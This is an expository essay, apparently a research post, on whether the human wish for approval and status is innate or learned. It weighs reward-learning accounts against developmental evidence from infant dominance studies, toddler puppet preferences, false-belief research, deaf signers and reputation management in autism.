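Nearly every child comes to want approval, but this doesn't much favor either the innate or the learned accounts. The learned accounts predict it too, because nearly every surviving child has had caregivers whose moods predicted what happened next. Children who had gained nothing when their caregivers were pleased would be more informative. If they wanted approval as much as other children do, that would count strongly against the learned accounts.

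Some people care much more about admiration than others, even though it is useful to everyone. This variation may be evidence of an innate drive, but learning could also explain it. Admiration is more useful to some people than to others, and people may also differ in how quickly they learn from its benefits. Cannell suggests that genes could affect status-seeking indirectly, for example by making one child more curious about the world and another keener to control it. The variation would be stronger evidence if researchers could show that it doesn't come from differences in experience, intelligence or other general traits.

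Persistence is the most important of these arguments, because a primary reward and a purely learned value should differ most after the benefits have stopped. People stop wanting some learned rewards as soon as they know the benefits are gone. For example, hardly anyone still wants a banknote as money after the government cancels it. Yet few people can stop minding a stranger's contempt by reminding themselves that they will never meet again. This contrast supports Byrnes, but some learned reactions also persist after people find out they were mistaken. Someone who was sick after eating oysters may feel queasy at the sight of them for years, even after learning that the illness came from a virus and not the oysters.

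Another argument that Byrnes makes, against a different idea, can be applied here. Suppose a man is infatuated with a woman who skateboards. At first, skateboarding itself may seem attractive to him. As he goes on learning, his brain separates the thought of her skateboarding, which leads to pleasure, from the thought of himself skateboarding, which doesn't. By the same reasoning, a purely learned love of admiration should narrow over the years to the admirers who can do something for us. If adults still enjoy being admired by people who are no use to them, that is evidence for a primary reward. The strength of this evidence depends on how finely the brain sorts its experiences. A learned love of admiration might stay broad, because strangers sometimes turn out to be useful and "admiration is good" is easier to learn than the same rule with a list of exceptions.

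### Must a want lead to immediate reward?

Byrnes also relies on the more general rule described earlier, which he added in May 2025. Under this rule, people want something only if it brings immediate primary reward or serves a conscious further goal, as when someone goes upstairs to fetch a sweater.

Like the rule's time limit, the requirement of a conscious goal may be too strict, because a deliberate pursuit can become automatic. Heyes compares this to driving, which takes full attention at first and little after years of practice. A young lawyer might begin by seeking the senior partners' favor to get promoted, and later do it without thinking about promotion. Byrnes could reply that the habit would fade without primary reward. But the lawyer still receives a salary, so the question is again whether delayed rewards can sustain a want.

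Even if the rest of the argument works, its conclusion depends on what counts as primary reward. A reader objected that Byrnes's rule seemed wrong if he meant only rewards that the brainstem triggers without relying on learned predictions. Byrnes replied that he was using the term more broadly. In his model of the brain, some circuits learn to predict bodily reactions such as disgust or arousal, and innate circuitry can respond to the prediction as if the reaction were already happening. He counts the resulting reward as primary, and excludes only reward based on a learned prediction of how good or bad something is overall.

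This answer makes the rule more plausible but means that less follows from it. Suppose the violinist's brain has learned that praise predicts a hug, and an innate circuit rewards her when she expects the bodily calm that a hug brings. Praise would then bring her immediate primary reward in Byrnes's sense, although her genes specify nothing about praise or admiration and she learned to want praise because it led to hugs. Byrnes's rule therefore supports the claim that some innate circuit responds when people feel admired, but not that the circuit evolved to respond to admiration.

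### The rewards that no one has to learn

The learned accounts start from different innate rewards. Skinner's account starts with food, warmth, relief from pain and the like. The people in the economists' model want consumption, a desirable spouse and a good life for their sons. Cannell assumes a drive for control, and he adds sexual attraction and mechanisms for love and empathy because control alone wouldn't lead people to mate or care for one another.

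Heyes assumes the innate rewards closest to a wish for approval. The genetic "starter kit" she proposes includes a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a greater sensitivity to social rewards than our primate ancestors had. She also describes hugs and smiles as direct social rewards from which young children learn. If a smile pleases a baby who has never received anything else from smiling people, at least one sign of approval is a primary reward, and the wish for status is not learned entirely from material benefits.

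Heyes's account would then be close to Byrnes's, but they would still disagree about what the innate machinery responds to. Unlike a smile, which a baby can see, the good opinion of a person in another room is invisible. Heyes would have to explain how children learn to enjoy being well thought of by people who aren't there, and why that enjoyment lasts when no smile follows. Byrnes would have to explain how genes could make that good opinion rewarding when nobody can see it.

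## What do infants and young children understand and want about rank?

If a wish for status appeared before children could learn what status brings, it would be hard to explain as a learned value. Psychologists have run many experiments on rank with infants and toddlers. Some test whether babies recognize who will give way to whom, and others test whether toddlers like winners better than losers, but most don't test whether children want status for themselves. The studies that come closest to testing this mostly involve older children, who have had more time to learn.

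### Expecting the bigger one to win

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers often measure how long infants look at things. A baby sits on a parent's lap and watches a scene until it is familiar. The researchers then show two endings and time how long the baby looks at each. If babies look longer at one ending, researchers usually conclude that it surprised them and that they expected the other.

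Thomsen and colleagues (2011), in *Big and Mighty*, used this method to test whether babies expect a small character to give way to a large one. Their cartoon had two blocks of different sizes, each with an eye and a mouth. Each block first crossed a platform alone, one from the left and one from the right. Then both tried to cross, met in the middle and bumped into each other three times. In one ending, the small block bowed down and moved aside to let the large one pass. In the other, the large block gave way.

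The researchers froze the last picture and measured how long each baby went on looking. Sixteen infants aged 11 to 16 months looked for an average of 20 seconds when the large block had given way, and 12 seconds when the small one had. The researchers then tested 16 infants at each of several ages:

| Age | Looking time when the large block gave way | Looking time when the small block gave way |
|---|---|---|
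| 8 months | 6.0 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| 9 months | 11.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| 10 months | 21.7 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| 12 to 13 months | 29.0 seconds | 18.0 seconds |

The evidence is fairly strong for one-year-olds but weaker for the claim that the ability appears between 8 and 10 months. The researchers used a one-tailed test for each age group, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The result for ten-month-olds was barely significant (p = 0.048). A two-tailed test, which looks for a difference in either direction, would double the p-value to about 0.10, which is not significant.

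Babies might also have looked longer because a large block makes a larger movement when it bows. To check this, the researchers showed other infants the same bow by a block that was alone on the platform, or by one standing behind the other block's back. They also showed plain blocks without faces passing in front of one another. In all versions, babies looked about equally long whichever block was large. They also looked only briefly, 2 to 7 seconds on average, which left less room for a difference to appear. Still, the controls make it unlikely that babies were reacting only to the amount of movement, or to a belief that small things fall over more easily.

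Infants could have learned to expect large characters to win. Thomsen and colleagues point out that babies of nine or ten months are too young to have fought for rank themselves, but may have seen an older sibling take toys from a smaller child. To apply that experience to the cartoon, a baby would have to notice what a quarrel over a toy has in common with two blocks in each other's way. The researchers therefore think that infants can represent a conflict between two individuals' goals. This ability would help a baby learn about rank without making the baby want it.

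Younger infants seem to use a different cue. Pun, Birch and Baron (2016), in *Infants use relative numerical group size to infer social dominance*, report that infants as young as six months expect a character with more companions to win. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the researchers suggested that Thomsen's youngest infants failed because babies need time to learn how body size relates to dominance. Pun and other colleagues later found, in *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access*, that infants of 9 to 12 months expected the member of the larger group to win only if the companions could see the conflict. By that age, babies apparently treat companions as possible helpers and not just as a larger number of shapes.

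### From a single contest to a ranking

A rank lasts from one encounter to the next, unlike a single win. *Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants* (Mascaro and Csibra, 2012) tested whether infants expect the same character to keep winning. After seeing one character win a conflict with another, 15-month-olds expected it to win a new conflict between the two. Twelve-month-olds showed this expectation less clearly.

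However, neither age group showed signs of inferring that A can beat C after seeing A beat B and B beat C, an inference adults usually make. Mascaro and Csibra concluded that infants see dominance as a relationship between two individuals rather than a quality of one. In 2017, Regina Paxton Gazes and colleagues reported that infants of 10 to 13 months did make the inference when they watched puppets, so the age at which it appears is unsettled. This age matters for motive because a child can't want a high place in a group until she has some idea of the group as a ranking, though she could want to win a particular toy or please a particular person much earlier.

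Most of these experiments concern dominance, since one character wins and the other gives way. *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* found that 18-month-olds could infer rank without any sign of physical strength, but could not show whether they understood it as dominance or prestige.

Francesco Margoni and colleagues (2018) came closer to separating the two. They showed 21-month-olds a respected leader or a bully giving an order to three characters, who obeyed. The leader or bully then left, and the three either kept obeying or stopped. Infants looked longer at disobedience when the absent character was a leader, but about equally at both endings when it was a bully, the researchers explain in TheScienceBreaker's *Infants distinguish between leaders and bullies*. They concluded that infants expect people to obey an absent leader, but think people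 may or may not obey an absent bully.

Equal looking is harder to interpret than a difference, because babies also look equally at two endings when they are bored or confused. But when the bully stayed and could punish the other characters, infants did expect those characters to obey, so the infants had evidently followed the story. By 21 months, children probably distinguish power that depends on fear from power that doesn't. The experiment did not test which character a toddler would like to be.

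### What a longer look means

Infants don't always look longer at something because it surprises them. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed infants one doll, hid it behind a screen and added another. Infants looked longer when the screen fell to reveal one doll than when it revealed two, apparently because they could add. Cohen and Marks proposed instead that infants preferred familiar displays and larger numbers of objects. Carey (2002), in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants*, called this a strong challenge to existing explanations of the results. In another version of the experiment, infants who had already seen one doll many times looked longer at two, while infants who had already seen two looked longer at one. What they had seen earlier in the laboratory changed what they looked at, regardless of what they knew about addition.

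This explanation works less well for the blocks. Babies had watched both blocks cross the platform beforehand, so neither ending should have been much more familiar than the other. But the example shows why experiments on rank need controls and researchers can't infer an infant's expectations from looking time alone.

Sometimes surprise isn't a plausible explanation for a long look. *Toddlers’ sensitivity to dominance traits from faces* found that toddlers of 18 and 24 months looked longer at faces that adults see as less dominant, though nothing unexpected had happened. The toddlers may have liked those faces or may have been avoiding the more dominant ones. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) list surprise, interest, confusion and preference as possible reasons for a long look, and say that researchers can rarely tell them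 apart in experiments.

### Whom toddlers like

Researchers can test whether children prefer people of high or low rank by letting them choose. *Toddlers prefer those who win but not when they win by force* (Thomas, Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments of this kind. In one, toddlers aged 21 to 31 months watched two puppets try to cross a stage in opposite directions until one moved out of the way. When offered both puppets, 20 of 23 toddlers reached for the winner. Another group saw one puppet win by knocking the other down, and 18 of those 22 toddlers chose the puppet that had fallen, according to UCI News' *Toddlers choose winners who win fairly, UCI study finds*.

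Younger infants made the opposite choice. In a similar experiment by Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka, 24 of 30 infants aged 10 to 16 months reached for the puppet that yielded, according to UCI News' *Infants 10 to 16 months old prefer those who yield in conflicts*. The infants showed no preference when both puppets got what they wanted without a conflict, so they were probably reacting to the yielding itself. Thomas compared the infants to low-ranking animals that avoid high-ranking ones for fear of attack, in UCI School of Social Sciences' *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* (2019). Sarnecka thought something changes between 16 and 21 months.

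If children chose puppets at random, 20 or more of 23 toddlers would pick the winner in only about one of every 4,000 experiments, and 24 or more of 30 infants would pick the yielding puppet in about one of every 1,400. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but such small groups still give imprecise estimates. The true share of infants who prefer the yielding puppet could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 92 percent. The two age groups also come from separate studies, and nobody followed the same children from one preference to the other.

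If the change is real, it doesn't fit a simple preference for high rank that is active from the first year. The preference could instead mature later, or children could learn it as they see that winners make useful friends. Thomas told MEL Magazine that two years is fairly old in developmental terms and that toddlers have already learned about the world. Sarnecka took toddlers' dislike of the violent puppet as a good sign about their homes. Both comments are consistent with experience shaping the choice.

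The choice is also weak evidence about the child's own ambitions. Aarhus BSS's *Toddlers prefer winners* describes the toddlers as preferring to affiliate with winners. A small child might do that for protection, without wanting to be a winner.

### When other laboratories repeat the experiment

Findings from a similar method in research on kindness have been hard to reproduce. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. In a different version, one puppet helped open a box and another interfered. The original researchers found that 75 percent of nine-month-olds chose the helper, but Salvadori,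 Blazsekova and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in two attempts, reported in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015).

ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers who run shared infant experiments, repeated the hill experiment in a much larger test across 37 laboratories and again found no preference for helpers. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, which reports the results, concluded that the preference may be weaker than earlier studies suggested, may develop later, or may not exist. Hamlin is a coauthor of the 2026 review by McMillan and colleagues that discusses this result.

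The idea may still be partly right. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference with a scene involving a ball, measuring looking instead of reaching. The paper suggests that the ball scene has a stronger effect, or that looking is a more sensitive measure because a baby reaches only once and may do so for many reasons.

These failures don't directly contradict the experiments on winners, which used different scenes and, in the toddlers' case, older children. But they show that a preference can seem clear in a few small studies and then disappear in a large one. None of the consortium's first four projects tested preferences about rank. Until many laboratories have tried the puppet contest, the apparent switch from preferring yielders to preferring winners is better treated as a promising result than as a stage all children go through.

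Larger samples would not make each infant's responses more consistent. McMillan and colleagues note that the same infant may respond differently on another occasion, even when an experiment reliably shows a preference in a whole group. So if a study found no link between babies' choices of puppets and their ambition as teenagers, the reason might be that the test did not measure each baby's preference reliably. This makes it difficult to study whether people who want status intensely already differed from others as infants.

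### Copying and following the admired

Older children also use other people's attention to decide whom to learn from. Maciej Chudek and colleagues (2012) showed three- and four-year-olds bystanders watching one adult for ten seconds and ignoring another. The children's odds of copying the watched adult were more than twice their odds of copying the ignored one.

In a second experiment, bystanders watched an adult use unfamiliar objects. Children then tended to copy how she used objects but not which food she chose. When bystanders had watched someone choose food, the pattern reversed. Children apparently treated the bystanders' attention as a sign of what a person was good at, as Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige predicts. But by age three, children have had many chances to notice that people look at things worth looking at, so the experiment can't show that they inherited this habit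 of copying.

In *Children's social evaluation toward prestige-based and dominance-based powerholders*, Amakusa, Meng and Kanakogi (2022) told five- and six-year-olds about one character who had gained power through threats and violence and another who had gained it through skill and generosity. Children more often chose the skilled and generous character as a friend and as a leader. They also expected this character to win a resource that both characters wanted. Children of this age thus see prestige as a source of power as well as a likeable quality.

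Young children judge rank somewhat differently from adults. In *How do preschoolers and adults ascribe authority?*, preschoolers thought taller people had more authority, while adults thought people who had refused to help someone had more. The preschoolers understood that helping was nice but did not treat a refusal as a sign of power. If adults want to be able to refuse requests, they want something that preschoolers haven't yet learned to recognize as high rank.

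### Wanting to look good

Children show most clearly that they want others to think well of them when they behave differently because someone is watching. Sara Valencia Botto and Philippe Rochat (2018) tested this in 144 children aged 14 to 24 months, using a toy robot that moved when someone pressed a remote control. In one experiment, an adult showed the child how the remote worked and then either watched the child or turned away to read a magazine. Children hesitated more before pressing the remote when the adult watched.

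That might be ordinary shyness, so the researchers next gave the adult two remotes. The adult reacted happily after pressing one and with dismay after pressing the other. Children later used the approved remote more while the adult watched, and the disapproved remote more while the adult was reading. The pattern disappeared in a control experiment where the adult reacted neutrally to both. In another experiment, one adult reacted happily to a remote and another reacted to it with dismay. Children pressed it more when the approving adult was watching.

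Botto and Rochat concluded that children are sensitive to others' evaluation by 24 months. This is stronger evidence of what children want for themselves than the puppet experiments provide, because the children were managing an adult's reaction to them. But they might have been avoiding trouble instead of seeking approval. A toddler who has often heard "uh-oh" just before an adult took something away has good reason to wait until the adult isn't looking. To distinguish the two motives, researchers would need to test whether children will give something up for praise when they can't be scolded.

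The experiment also didn't involve ranking. A child can want one adult to be pleased with her without wanting to be above anyone, so the result fits Byrnes's proposed drive for approval better than a drive for high standing, though learning could also explain it. The result doesn't show how much a child has to understand about the adult's thoughts, since most children don't pass standard false-belief tests until about age four.

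In a 2012 experiment by Jan Engelmann, Esther Herrmann and Michael Tomasello, five-year-olds shared more and stole less when another child watched than when they were alone. Chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not a groupmate watched. Fear of punishment is a weaker explanation for the children's behavior because the child watching had less power to punish them than an adult would.

The comparison with chimpanzees is suggestive, but the two species grow up very differently. Human children hear adults praise sharing and condemn stealing from an early age, and a child known as a thief loses playmates. Chimpanzees have little reason to learn that a groupmate's view of such behavior matters. The experiment shows that five-year-olds care about their reputation for fairness in a way these chimpanzees did not, but it can't show whether children inherit that concern or inherit an ability to learn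 it. It also doesn't show that chimpanzees are indifferent to rank, because they may not gain rank by sharing food.

Children form rankings before they manage their reputations in this way. *Children and Adults Use Physical Size and Numerical Alliances* cites research showing that toddlers have social hierarchies. But if two toddlers repeatedly want the same truck and the stronger one usually gets it, a ranking will form even if both want only the truck.

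### Popularity in adolescence

A more direct test of the wish for rank is to ask older children to choose between rank and other things they value. Kathryn LaFontana and Antonius Cillessen (2010) did this with 1,013 people from first grade through the end of college. Participants read about situations in which becoming more popular would mean sacrificing friendship, achievement, kindness, obeying the rules or romance. The preference for popularity was strongest in early adolescence.

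The choices were hypothetical, and an eight-year-old may know that adults expect her to put kindness first. The rise and fall with age is still informative because it measures what people say they would give up for status, but it doesn't show whether the desire for status is innate. An inherited drive could strengthen at puberty, but many American children also move to a larger school around then, where they know fewer people and a good reputation can bring invitations, allies and protection from bullies. Popularity may matter less later, once they have close friends and adult plans. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing children of the same age who are at different stages of puberty, or children who change schools at different ages.

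Popularity in this sense differs from being liked. *Positive and Negative Leadership in Late Childhood* asked children which classmates were leaders, were popular, bullied others or defended victims. Some popular leaders were mainly defenders, while others were mainly bullies. The bullying leaders had fewer friends, and their classmates rejected them more often. A child who wants to be popular might therefore accept being disliked, which would be strange if she wanted popularity only as a means to affection. But the study measured who had rank, not who wanted it, and some children may become popular without trying.

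### What a two-year-old has already learned

The wish to please others appears much earlier than the wish to be popular, but a two-year-old has already received a lot of social reward. If a pleased adult has fed, hugged or helped her ten times a day since birth, that comes to about 7,300 occasions by her second birthday, far more than the 210 or so that even slow learning required in the earlier example. So the children's age in Botto and Rochat's experiment doesn't by itself rule out learning.

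We also can't infer from the age of 24 months when an innate drive would begin. To pass the test, a child has to remember how an adult reacted, notice whether the adult is watching and control what she does with the remote. A one-year-old might enjoy approval just as much but be unable to show it this way.

Early onset makes some explanations less likely. A two-year-old can't be calculating how a good reputation will help her get a salary, an office or a spouse. If she already cares about an adult's good opinion, adult ambition and the inequalities of school and work can't have created that concern, though they may later turn it into a desire for rank. The remaining explanations are an innate response to approval and a value learned from the people who look after her.

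Researchers could make better progress by studying how experience changes the age at which children begin to care about approval. Some parents are much more consistent than others in what they do when they are pleased. If approval gets its value from the benefits that follow it, children of consistent parents should begin to care about it sooner. If caring about approval comes mainly from maturation, children of consistent and inconsistent parents should begin at about the same age, provided they can understand the test equally well.

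## Must a child understand other minds before it can want their good opinion?

People can't see what others think of them, so wanting to be well thought of seems to require theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others. If genes provided that ability at birth, they could also attach a reward to the thought that somebody admires you. If children have to learn it, an innate drive for esteem must either emerge only after they have learned it or start from something simpler that a baby can see or hear, such as a smile.

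How much a child has to understand depends on what she wants. Suppose a girl finishes a jigsaw puzzle and her father beams at her. To enjoy this, she only needs to see that he is pleased. To make it happen again, she has to remember what pleased him and check that he is looking. If she takes the credit for a puzzle her brother finished, she has to know that her father can believe something untrue. Psychologists have tested this last kind of understanding the most.

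### The false-belief task

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a story that researchers have since adapted many times. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The experimenter asks a child where Maxi will look for the chocolate. A child who understands that Maxi has a false belief should say the cupboard, but most three-year-olds say the drawer.

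*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies of such tasks. Until about 41 months, children did worse than chance because they kept naming the chocolate's real location. They were right half the time at 44 months and did better than chance from 48 months. Each extra year multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.94, enough to raise a group from 50 percent correct to about 75 percent. Children had just as much trouble with their own past beliefs. A three-year-old who opens a crayon box and finds candy tends to say that she expected candy all along.

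Some changes made the task easier. When the experimenter said that someone had moved the chocolate to trick Maxi, a group that would otherwise have scored 50 percent scored about 66 percent. But mentioning the trick helped children of all ages about equally, and the younger ones still did worse. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of the mind changes at this age, and that three-year-olds don't fail merely because the task confuses them.

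Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta-Analysis*, replied that these results do not advance theory about the mechanisms behind theory of mind. To answer correctly, a child also has to follow the story and hold back the obvious answer. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of almost 10,000 children and found a moderate link between false-belief scores and executive function, which includes this kind of self-control. So some children may understand Maxi's belief and still blurt out "the drawer". But the link would also appear if children needed self-control to learn about beliefs.

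### Do infants already understand beliefs?

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, replaced the story with a scene that infants could watch. Each of 56 infants, aged about 15 months, saw a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. In one version, the toy then slid into a yellow box while closed doors blocked her view. When she opened the doors and reached into a box, infants looked longer if she chose the yellow one, where the toy was. In another version, she saw the toy move to the yellow box but missed its return to the green one, and infants looked longer if she reached into the green box. They apparently expected her to search where she believed the toy to be, even when she was wrong.

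Infants might have used a simpler rule, that people look for things where they last saw them. To apply it, infants would have to keep track of what the woman had seen, but they wouldn't need to know what a belief is. Onishi and Baillargeon raise this possibility but reject it, partly because they assume that children are born with a system for explaining behavior by mental states, which is the point in dispute. Their stronger reason is that in their further experiments, infants could predict where someone would search even when that person had not seen the toy disappear and had to work out its location from clues.

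A related method has replicated poorly in other laboratories. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds look ahead to the place where a mistaken person is about to search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to find this in 48 children and then in another 78. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, by Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), describes a further attempt with 160 children, which two of the original researchers joined. Only about half of the children looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider anyone's beliefs. Since the method did not reliably get children to predict actions, its results can't count as evidence for or against their understanding of belief.

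ManyBabies, the consortium that repeated the experiment on helpers, then tested a more basic ability. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people look ahead differently depending on whether someone knows a fact. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. The toddlers may have lacked the understanding, or the test may have failed to bring it out. The test also measured something different from the two-box experiment, so it does not refute that result. Still, there is less evidence now than in 2007 that one-year-olds understand false beliefs.

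Some researchers still report early understanding with other methods. Woo (2022) concluded in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* that toddlers judge people by what they meant to do, even when a false belief leads to a different outcome.

### Growing up with little conversation

Most deaf children have hearing parents who can't sign, so they miss much of the talk through which other children hear about thoughts and feelings. Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, review what happens to their theory of mind. In one of the studies they cover, Peterson and Siegal gave three false-belief tasks to Australian children and compared several groups:

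| Group | Average age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf children with a deaf signer at home | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |
| Deaf children with less severe hearing loss who spoke | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Autistic children | 9 years 6 months | 1.59 |
| Deaf children from hearing families who learned to sign late | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |

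Nine-year-old late signers did worse than hearing four-year-olds. Deafness itself can't be the reason, because deaf children who had signed with their families did as well as anyone. The three deaf groups also scored similarly on nonverbal intelligence, and their teachers rated their current language about equally good, though such ratings are crude.

Conversation may continue to matter at school. In a study by Meristo and colleagues, native signers at bilingual schools in Estonia averaged 82 percent on eight tasks, the same as hearing children, while those at schools that concentrated on speech and lipreading averaged 56 percent. The children were not randomly assigned to schools, so other differences between them could have contributed.

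A more extreme comparison comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children who came together in a new school in the late 1970s and early 1980s invented a sign language that younger children later learned from them. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, showed signers a series of pictures in which a boy moves another boy's toy while the owner is out of the room. Participants then chose a final picture that showed where the owner would look for it when he returned. The inventors, by then adults, passed less often than those who had learned the language from them, and used fewer words for mental states. In another Nicaraguan study, by Morgan and Kegl, 10 of 11 people who had learned to sign before age ten passed a false-belief test, compared with 4 of 11 who had learned after twelve.

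Some deaf Nicaraguans never join a signing community and communicate with their own gestures, which researchers call homesign. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, used almost no words to test four such adults. Each participant saw plates with one, two and four cookies, picked the plate of four as the best and discovered that those cookies were ceramic. They could then earn money by predicting which plate a newcomer would pick. All four homesigners failed to predict that the newcomer would make the same mistake. They also failed a similar test with a matchbox that held a key. Yet they had no trouble telling what someone across the table could see, or what an instant photograph would show once the scene it captured had changed.

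Four homesigners are too few to settle much, especially since only half of the hearing adults with little schooling passed the cookie test. If homesigners were as likely to pass as those adults, all four would fail about 6 percent of the time. For the matchbox test, which three of eight hearing adults passed, the figure is about 15 percent. The hearing adults' failures also suggest that the tests require more than a concept of belief.

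The homesigners' social lives may be better evidence about the wish for esteem than their test scores. Gagne and Coppola describe them as readily sociable with friends and strangers, with no sign of social impairment. Nobody has tested whether they also like to be admired and mind being mocked, but if they do, then people can want esteem without the understanding that these tests measure.

The age at which hearing children pass also varies by country. Wellman and colleagues estimated that when American children are old enough to answer correctly half the time, Australian children of the same age do so 69 percent of the time and Japanese children 40 percent. Given how fast the odds of a correct answer rise with age, this puts Australian children about nine months ahead of American children, and American children about four months ahead of Japanese children. In every country, however, children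 went from mostly wrong to mostly right in the same way.

### Is mind-reading taught, or does it mature?

The psychologist Heyes, who thinks people learn to value following norms, and the neuroscientist Chris Frith have argued that children learn to read minds much as they learn to read print. Adults pass the skill on, largely by talking about what people think and want. If Heyes and Frith are right, infants' behavior in looking experiments needs another explanation. Heyes's explanation is "submentalizing", which Meristo and Surian describe as general processes, such as the automatic pull of attention, that can look like mind-reading without involving any thought about minds.

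This account fits the deaf children well, since late signers had plenty of people to watch and mainly lacked conversation. It also explains why the homesigners, after decades of social life, could work out what others saw but not what others falsely believed.

Nativists, who think people inherit a specialized mechanism for understanding minds, can accept much of this evidence. An inherited mechanism may need experience to develop normally, as vision needs light. Conversation might also train the memory and self-control that children need for the tests, rather than teach them what a belief is. The homesigners' success with the photograph makes this second explanation less convincing, because that task also required them to remember an earlier scene and ignore the present one. Meristo and Surian also cite recent experiments in which general limits on attention and memory could not explain toddlers'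 success at nonverbal tasks.

The one study that might show an effect of conversation before age two is hard to trust. Meristo and colleagues showed toddlers a cartoon in which a mouse changes its hiding place while a cat is away. All ten hearing toddlers looked first toward the exit where the cat would wrongly expect the mouse, and none of the ten toddlers with hearing loss did. The task used no words, so difficulty with the instructions can't explain the difference. But the study measured where toddlers looked in anticipation, as did the experiments that failed to replicate, and such a sharp difference in such a small sample needs repeating.

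On most of these positions, children have no concept of belief in their first year, so an innate drive for esteem could not use one then. If Heyes is right, children acquire the concept at around four. In *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies* (2005), Leslie, a nativist, took the two-box experiment as support for a mechanism that matures during the second year. A drive could depend on the concept from the start only if children are born with it or something close to it.

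### Being able to manage a reputation and wanting to

Older children need to understand beliefs to see why people hide their feelings. Banerjee and Yuill studied this in four- to six-year-olds in *Children's understanding of self-presentational display rules* (1999). For example, a boy who falls over might keep a straight face so that his friends won't think he is a baby. To understand him, a child has to think about what he wants his friends to think. Banerjee and Yuill also gave the children a second-order false-belief task, which tests whether a child can tell what one person thinks another person thinks. As the researchers had predicted, children who did better on this task also understood such false expressions better.

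Banerjee (2002), however, studied 48 more children in *Children's Understanding of Self-Presentational Behavior* and found that even those who clearly could reason about others' beliefs about the self differed in how often they noticed someone trying to make an impression. Those who noticed also attributed embarrassment to story characters differently from the rest. Banerjee suggested that social motivation matters in addition to reasoning. But both studies measured how children explain other people's behavior, and a child may care what her friends think long before she can explain why anyone would.

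Research on autistic adults bears more directly on what people want for themselves. In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, Izuma and colleagues (2011) had adults decide whether to donate to charity, alone and with someone watching. Non-autistic adults donated more often when watched, while autistic adults donated about as often either way. Both groups did better on a test of attention when someone watched, so the autistic adults had evidently noticed the observer. Izuma and colleagues concluded that autistic people lack the ability to take into account what others think of them. But the donation results would be the same if the autistic adults knew what the observer might think and cared less about it.

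Cage, Pellicano and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Reputation Management* (2013). They asked 20 non-autistic and 19 autistic adults to donate to a charity and to a person. For half of each group, the person receiving the donations was also the observer, and would later have a chance to give something back. The autistic adults again gave no more to charity when watched. But when the observer could repay them, both groups gave that person more when watched, though the increase was smaller among autistic adults. The autistic participants' own reports also suggested that they knew their behavior might affect the observer.

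Cage and her coauthors take this to mean that autistic adults can manage their reputations but are less inclined to. That conclusion is tentative because each condition had only about ten people. Giving to someone who may give back might not involve reputation, because people can learn that generosity brings returns without considering anyone's opinion. The participants' reports are evidence against that explanation, and on balance a difference in motive seems more likely than a complete lack of ability.

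If the difference is one of motive, it is some evidence against the view that people seek status only as a means to other things. These autistic adults responded to the prospect of repayment, so they could see when a good impression was useful, but an audience alone did not affect them as it does other people. An innate pleasure in approval that varies in strength would explain this. Learning might also explain it, if other people's approval had brought autistic people fewer benefits while they were growing up.

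The evidence from children is less clear. *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* (Cage, Bird and Pellicano, 2016) compared 33 autistic children with 33 non-autistic children in an online game. Neither group gave more when watched, and the autistic children gave less. This result can't show what autistic children lack, because the non-autistic children didn't give more either. When the game openly put the children's reputations at risk, some autistic children protected theirs, and the groups did not differ. This behavior was associated with social motivation in the non-autistic children and with reciprocity in the autistic children.

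*Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* reports that boys who took less pleasure in company also flattered an experimenter less. The researchers acknowledge that such a correlation can't separate the effect of weaker motivation from that of weaker theory of mind.

Many autistic people care a good deal about what others think. According to the review *Audience effects*, about 30 percent of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people react more strongly to an audience. Autism can thus affect theory of mind, the pleasure of approval and the fear of disapproval, and its effects vary from person to person, so it is a poor test of whether wanting esteem requires theory of mind.

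### A drive that needs beliefs and a drive that starts from smiles

Genes could in principle build an innate drive for esteem around a concept of belief, so that a child would be rewarded when she thought somebody had a high opinion of her. Such a drive would respond to esteem itself, since a stranger's private admiration would satisfy it but a forced smile would not. But it would have no effect until the child understood beliefs. If the verbal tasks correctly show when children acquire that understanding, most children would show no sign of the drive until about age four, and late-signing deaf children would show none until years later.

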